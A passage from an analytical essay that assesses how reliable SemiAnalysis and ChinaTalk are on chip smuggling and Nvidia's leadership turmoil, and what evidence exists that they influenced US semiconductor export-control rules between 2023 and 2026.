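"Nvidia and the World Without Jensen" shows how these problems can combine. Patel and colleagues published it on 12 November 2026, about a day after Huang resigned. They gave the 1.5-gigawatt figure and wrote that they believed the resignation was "directly tied to the vast smuggling of GPUs" and that the US intelligence community was a large part of the push to remove him.

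They did label these as beliefs. But the shipment figure comes straight after the claim about smuggling, so it looks like evidence for that claim. It isn't, because even an exactly right figure wouldn't show why a board of directors acted. The opening of the article offers little evidence of the motive beyond the speed of events, since Huang left "after only four days". Tom's Hardware then put the theory in a headline that credited it to "leading analysts".

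The opposite soon happened. On 17 November Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him (Stanciuc 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*; Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The board had consulted senior US officials and was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. President Trump took credit for persuading the board.

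The government's quick approval of Huang's return counts against the SemiAnalysis theory that intelligence officials forced him out over smuggling, but it doesn't disprove it. Agencies can disagree with the White House, and the board was also under pressure from a falling share price and from technology executives who wanted Huang back. Nvidia gave a different reason for its internal investigation, citing reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. In the same announcement, Nvidia also described a new board committee on national security and export controls and a search for a chief compliance officer. The board was clearly thinking about export compliance by then, though the committee may have been a response to the political pressure of the previous two weeks. The company's investigation is still open, and Nolan cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Securities and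 Exchange Commission is looking into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

Other parts of the article did better. Patel and colleagues predicted that restrictions on China would tighten much faster with Huang gone, and the remote-access rule took effect a week later. But officials are unlikely to have written a 132-page rule in a week, so they were probably working on it while Huang was still in charge. Patel and colleagues also argued that Nvidia is unusually dependent on Huang, with about 60 people reporting directly to him and no obvious successor. Investors seem to agree. Nolan reports that Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday on the day he returned.

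The article is strongest on how Nvidia works, which SemiAnalysis studies for a living, and weakest on what officials in Washington wanted. Even in the part on Nvidia, readers can't assess some of the sourcing. An unnamed "executive" told the authors that one likely successor would never want the job, and they don't say whether the executive works at Nvidia.

In one of its job advertisements, SemiAnalysis asks senior analysts for research that "identifies what remains unknown", which is a good standard for this kind of writing. The firm seemed more careful by December, when Nanos and colleagues began by repeating the 1.5-gigawatt figure but left out the claim about why Huang had gone.

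### When agreement isn't confirmation

SemiAnalysis analysts joined at least four ChinaTalk episodes between October 2023 and April 2025. If Schneider cites a chip figure a month after such an episode, he may be repeating Patel's figure rather than confirming it independently.

Written estimates can also seem to confirm each other when they share a source. ChinaTalk's smuggling count relies on CNAS for 2024, so the two agree about that year because they use the same estimate. Tim Fist, who helped build the CNAS model, has also written with Schneider.

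None of these people is doing anything wrong. Few analysts know this subject well, and an interviewer who can question Patel directly helps listeners. They also still disagree despite their joint appearances, as they do over rented chips. But it still helps to find out where a number originated. ChinaTalk's count of Huawei's chips, for example, is within 5% of the SemiAnalysis figure. That agreement is reassuring only if Zakaria didn't rely on SemiAnalysis, which readers can check in Zakaria's published assumptions.

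### What to read alongside them

The rival advice is to read more widely, and some of the alternatives fill particular gaps:

- ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, translates Chinese writing about AI. It lets a reader see what Chinese engineers, academics and journalists argue about among themselves.
- Concordia AI's newsletter covers AI safety and governance in China. Concordia is based in Beijing, so it starts from a different place than the Washington think tanks.
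- CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates Chinese policy documents and publishes long reports with their methods explained. It is slower than either publication and easier to cite.
- Epoch AI publishes estimates of chips and computing power with ranges and stated assumptions. It is the best place to check a SemiAnalysis number.
- Asianometry, by Jon Y, explains the history and engineering of chipmaking in videos and a newsletter. It suits people who don't yet know how a chip factory works. It is a separate publication but a friendly one: SemiAnalysis uses Jon Y's praise on its own website.
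- Fabricated Knowledge, founded by Doug O'Laughlin, explains semiconductor companies from an investor's point of view. It is no longer much of a second opinion, because O'Laughlin is now president of SemiAnalysis, according to SemiAnalysis' *Doug O’Laughlin*, and co-wrote the article about Huang.
- The rules themselves are free in the Federal Register. They are hard going, but they settle what a rule covers and when it takes effect, which summaries sometimes get wrong. The public comments on the remote-access rule are also a good way to find out which companies object to it and why.

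## Their influence on export-control debates

ChinaTalk and SemiAnalysis clearly have readers in Washington. Whether they have changed any export control is harder to show. Four kinds of evidence bear on it, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. **Readership:** officials say they read or listen.
2. **Citation:** an official document, a company or a researcher cites a piece.
3. **Timing:** a rule follows a piece that urged it.
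4. **A record:** a document or a participant's account shows that a piece changed a decision.

The publication of an article before a rule is persuasive evidence of influence only if the article asked for something specific that few other people wanted. A record of that influence could be a passage in the explanation BIS publishes with each rule, an internal email, or a former official's account of the drafting. None of the cases below has such a record.

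### Praise from officials

The evidence of readership comes mostly from ChinaTalk's own pages. On the introductory page, Schneider quotes Jake Sullivan ("I like it") and H.R. McMaster, who calls the podcast a "go-to Peloton listen". McMaster had left government years before BIS wrote the first chip controls, so of the two, only Sullivan had power over them.

Peter Harrell, a former senior director for international economics at the National Security Council, offers more informative praise. *How Will China Shape Our Future?*, the front page of ChinaTalk's corporate site, quotes him at length. He says the show lets experts explain complicated issues in a way that senior policymakers "can actually understand". That is useful, and it could shape how an official sees a problem without leaving any trace. But publishers choose their own endorsements, and neither Sullivan nor Harrell mentions a decision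 that ChinaTalk affected. Sullivan was still in office in December 2024, when the administration issued a chip rule that Schneider graded C+.

### Citations from both sides

The AI developer Anthropic cited SemiAnalysis when it asked the Commerce Department to keep the AI Diffusion rule. Six of the 53 footnotes in Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cite SemiAnalysis. Five refer to one article about a Huawei computing system, which Anthropic used to show that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. The sixth supports a claim that Chinese labs stockpile and smuggle American chips.

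The efficiency figure is weaker evidence for Anthropic's case than it seems. Inefficient chips are a serious disadvantage where electricity is scarce, but SemiAnalysis had written six months earlier that China can easily find power for data centres. A Chinese company can make up for weak chips by running more of them, so the number of chips Huawei can manufacture matters more than their efficiency.

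Anthropic also used SemiAnalysis's data but did not share its opinion of the AI diffusion rule. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, called the rule "regulatory capture", meaning it favoured some of the companies it was supposed to regulate. They expected Microsoft, Google and Amazon to get approval easily and Oracle to lose the most, because too much of its planned capacity was in countries the rule restricted. They also expected Malaysia to suffer, where they were tracking about three gigawatts of data centres under development. They thought total chip shipments might barely change, because companies would build in the United States or allied countries instead.

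They also pointed out a loophole. A buyer in most countries could order up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence, so smugglers could place many small orders through shell companies. Anthropic asked Commerce to lower this limit but cited nobody for the idea, and any careful reader of the rule could have noticed the problem. Although Anthropic cited SemiAnalysis six times, it did not persuade the administration, which then declined to enforce the rule at all.

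Opponents of controls can quote the firm as well. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) that sets out both sides of the debate, quotes Patel as saying on a podcast in February 2025 that "China will win because of these restrictions long-term". In the same sentence, Patel made an exception in case AI has large effects soon. ICLE includes the exception, but someone attacking export controls could easily leave it out.

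ICLE also quotes Patel on the other side, as saying that a country needs a great deal of compute to get economic or military benefits from a model after training it. These remarks are consistent. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues had written that the restrictions made sense if AI was about to decide the balance of power, but were shortsighted if it took longer. SemiAnalysis has been less consistent on whether controls work. It ran the headline "US Sanctions Have Failed" in September 2023, and in October 2024 it called the existing controls effective but in need of updates.

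When both sides use the same source, they usually trust its facts and disagree about something else. Here they disagree about how soon AI will matter and how quickly China can replace American technology, and chip counts can't settle either question. SemiAnalysis has influenced which numbers people use in their arguments. That is useful, but a newcomer can't infer from it which policy the numbers support, or even which policy SemiAnalysis favours.

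The ICLE brief cites ChinaTalk only for its English version of an interview with Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liang said that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Supporters of export controls like this quotation, and ChinaTalk helped make it available to people who don't read Chinese.

### The 2023 rule and Nvidia's redesigned chips

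On 12 September 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were failing. Huawei had just released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, but the article's best argument was about Nvidia.

The 2022 controls restricted chips based on both their computing power and the speed of their connections to other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on the connections. Nvidia kept the computing power the same, cut the main connections to 400, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Patel and colleagues explained that the lower speed hardly mattered because, even in the largest clusters, each chip used only about 50 gigabytes a second to reach chips outside its own server. They noted that the rule allowed a company to export a chip with ten times the computing power of an H100 if its connections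 were slow enough.

Five weeks later BIS dropped the connection test and set limits based on computing performance. The timing is better evidence of SemiAnalysis's influence than the details are. The article ended with a list of 20 things the US could restrict, including chips that perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second. If that means 8-bit operations, as it usually does, the limit would have left Nvidia's A100, which performs 624 trillion, legal. BIS instead set its main threshold at 4,800 units of total processing performance, and the A100 scores 4,992. BIS apparently chose the number to cover the A100 and its Chinese version.

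The list is also too broad to be good evidence of influence. It covers most kinds of chipmaking equipment, so almost any later rule would match some of it. Patel and colleagues wrote that they weren't "advocating for any of these specifically".

BIS had other reasons to act. Nvidia was selling the A800 and H800 openly, so officials could learn about the loophole without reading a newsletter. ICLE quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks Washington overreacted to Huawei's phone and tightened the controls as a result. Schneider later called the October 2023 update "delayed", which suggests that work on it began well before the article came out.

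Nvidia responded to the new thresholds with another set of chips for China, including the H20. In November 2026 Patel and colleagues wrote that SemiAnalysis "originally broke" the story of Nvidia's chips for getting round US rules. The only evidence they give for being first is a link to their own article. Whether SemiAnalysis was first matters less for judging its influence than how slowly BIS responded. BIS left the H20 legal for well over a year, and by January 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia and its rivals had legally shipped more than a million chips designed for the Chinese market.

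### From October to December 2024

The closest thing to a test of SemiAnalysis's influence came a year later, when it named particular factories and made specific demands shortly before a new rule. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 28 October 2024) used satellite photographs to show how Chinese chipmakers were getting round the Entity List. Two SMIC fabs (chip factories) shared a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries silicon wafers between buildings. One fab was on the Entity List, while the other was free to import American tools.

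SemiAnalysis also found that Pengjin, a company tied to Huawei but not on the US Entity List, was building across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced chips that was on the list. Pensun, also unlisted, was next to SMIC. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

BIS released its new rule on 2 December. Schneider recorded an episode about it the same day with Patel and Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at CSIS. Welch and Schneider (2024) published the transcript in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* and warned that such a quick reading was provisional. The table compares the October article with what Patel and Allen said about the rule.

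| What SemiAnalysis criticised or urged | What the December rule did, according to Patel and Allen |
|---|---|
| Wafer bridges between listed and unlisted fabs | Added language on physically connected fabs, with a narrow scope |
| List Huawei's whole fab network and update the list monthly | Listed many suspected shell companies but left out more than half of Huawei's entities |
| Consider controlling any tool with American content | Covered tools containing any chip made with US equipment, but exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands |
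| Control critical components more tightly than tools | Listed more Chinese toolmakers and parts makers, but apparently still allowed sales of subsystems to unlisted firms |
| Presume that imported tools are for restricted purposes | Continued to wait for proof that a fab made advanced chips |

Matches between the companies SemiAnalysis named and those BIS added would be weak evidence of influence. PXW was already on the Entity List, and BIS left out CXMT, the memory maker that SemiAnalysis accused of relabelling its technology to escape the 2022 controls. That leaves Pengjin, Pensun and the Huawei-affiliated memory company Swaysure. Allen said that the new entries were mainly fabs that might pass equipment to Huawei or SMIC, so some overlap would be unsurprising. Even if BIS listed all three, it could have found them without SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues wrote that Nikkei Asia, Bloomberg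 and a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had already described the Huawei network. The committee is more likely than SemiAnalysis to have influenced BIS, since it wrote directly to the commerce secretary.

The language on connected fabs is the best match, because trade rules rarely mention wafer bridges. Patel thought the rule didn't fully deal with them, and Allen said it applied only where one fab could definitely use the other's equipment. Five weeks was long enough to add a clause but not to write the whole rule, which Allen said ran to more than 200 pages and involved negotiations with several agencies, American companies and allied governments. BIS could also have found the bridges itself, since Patel and colleagues said they found the suspicious sites in "trivial time" from satellite photos, and the US government has better satellites. A draft of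 the rule from before 28 October would probably settle where the language came from.

BIS rejected the most important demand in the article by Patel and colleagues, which was to assume that any tool sent to China might end up making advanced chips. On ChinaTalk, Allen compared this approach to how an agency can withdraw a suspected spy's security clearance without waiting for a conviction. BIS was instead treating Huawei's fabs as innocent until proven guilty. Patel added that this fails in practice because a company buys most of a fab's equipment before the fab makes its first chip, so the tools have arrived by the time officials have proof.

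This is a strong argument, but accepting it would mean blocking many sales to factories that really do make older chips. SemiAnalysis argued that American toolmakers could afford to lose these sales because they had enjoyed two of their best years under the controls. But SemiAnalysis itself attributed the boom to Chinese companies exploiting loopholes and buying ahead of the next rule, so it is weak evidence of how the toolmakers would do once BIS closed those loopholes.

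Patel and Schneider blamed industry lobbying for the gaps in the rule. CXMT was the largest Chinese customer of Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, and Patel said lobbyists had made sure loopholes remained. Officials gave the Financial Times a different reason for sparing some Huawei plants, saying the controls focused on advanced production. People familiar with the matter said some of the plants weren't operating yet. If Patel is right about the lobbying, it suggests companies with billions of dollars at stake had more say over the rule than SemiAnalysis did.

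Schneider argued that good export controls are fairly simple and require strict rules, billion-dollar fines to enforce them, and making allies comply. Allen gave the administration more credit, calling the rule stronger than the 2023 update. Guests may carry arguments like these to Congress. Allen, for example, later testified to a House committee about export controls, though he drew on his own CSIS research, so any credit for the testimony belongs mostly to him.

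### "Ban the H20"

In March 2025 ChinaTalk published *Ban the H20*, in which Somala argued that US controls concentrated on chips for training AI models and neglected inference, the work of running a model after training. The H20 is well suited to inference. About six weeks later the Trump administration restricted it, seemingly just as Somala had asked, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion, as Kahn (2025) reported in *Trump’s restrictions on Nvidia’s China sales may not be enough to contain*.

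But Somala was a guest author who had previously worked for the House Select Committee, so the idea may have come to ChinaTalk from Congress. Many others were also making the same argument. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a camp that took DeepSeek's success as a reason to extend the controls to chips like the H20.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has a better claim to influence. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argued that H20 sales already broke a rule about supercomputers and recommended that BIS stop them. According to IFP's editor's note, Nvidia disclosed shortly afterwards that the government had told it the same thing. Shared legal reasoning is much stronger evidence of influence than a shared general conclusion, but government lawyers had probably worked out their position before IFP published.

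Nvidia also had influence. On 14 April, Hausenloy (2025) wrote in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* that the administration had seemed ready to block the chip until days earlier, and linked the change to a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that Jensen Huang attended. The government restricted the chip anyway, but by August it was allowing H20 sales again in return for a 15% fee, which Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discussed on ChinaTalk in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz republished that episode, so ChinaTalk was reaching influential people even while the government was reversing a policy that ChinaTalk had published a case for.

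### The remote-access rule

In November 2026 Patel and colleagues called themselves "strong believers in some restrictions" but criticized poorly shaped ones, mainly RASA (a remote-access bill that had already passed the House) and similar legislation. Three days later BIS announced its own remote-access rule.

The article can't have started this. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that BIS was already studying how Chinese companies rent chips abroad, after a Chinese model called Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Rhodium Group attributes the final push to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed. It says Bessent had been pressing Commerce to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and Commerce had stalled for months. The rule also went against SemiAnalysis's own view of rented chips.

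ChinaTalk has a slightly stronger claim to influence than SemiAnalysis. Zakaria's estimate of rented chips came out in the spring, a few months before news of the BIS review. Judging by timing alone, the estimate could have influenced the review, but so could Kimi K3.

Public comments on the rule may provide better evidence. BIS usually discusses the comments it receives when it finalises a rule. If companies or think tanks submit ChinaTalk's estimates or SemiAnalysis's trade data, and BIS says it changed the rule because of those figures, there would finally be a record of one of these publications affecting a decision.
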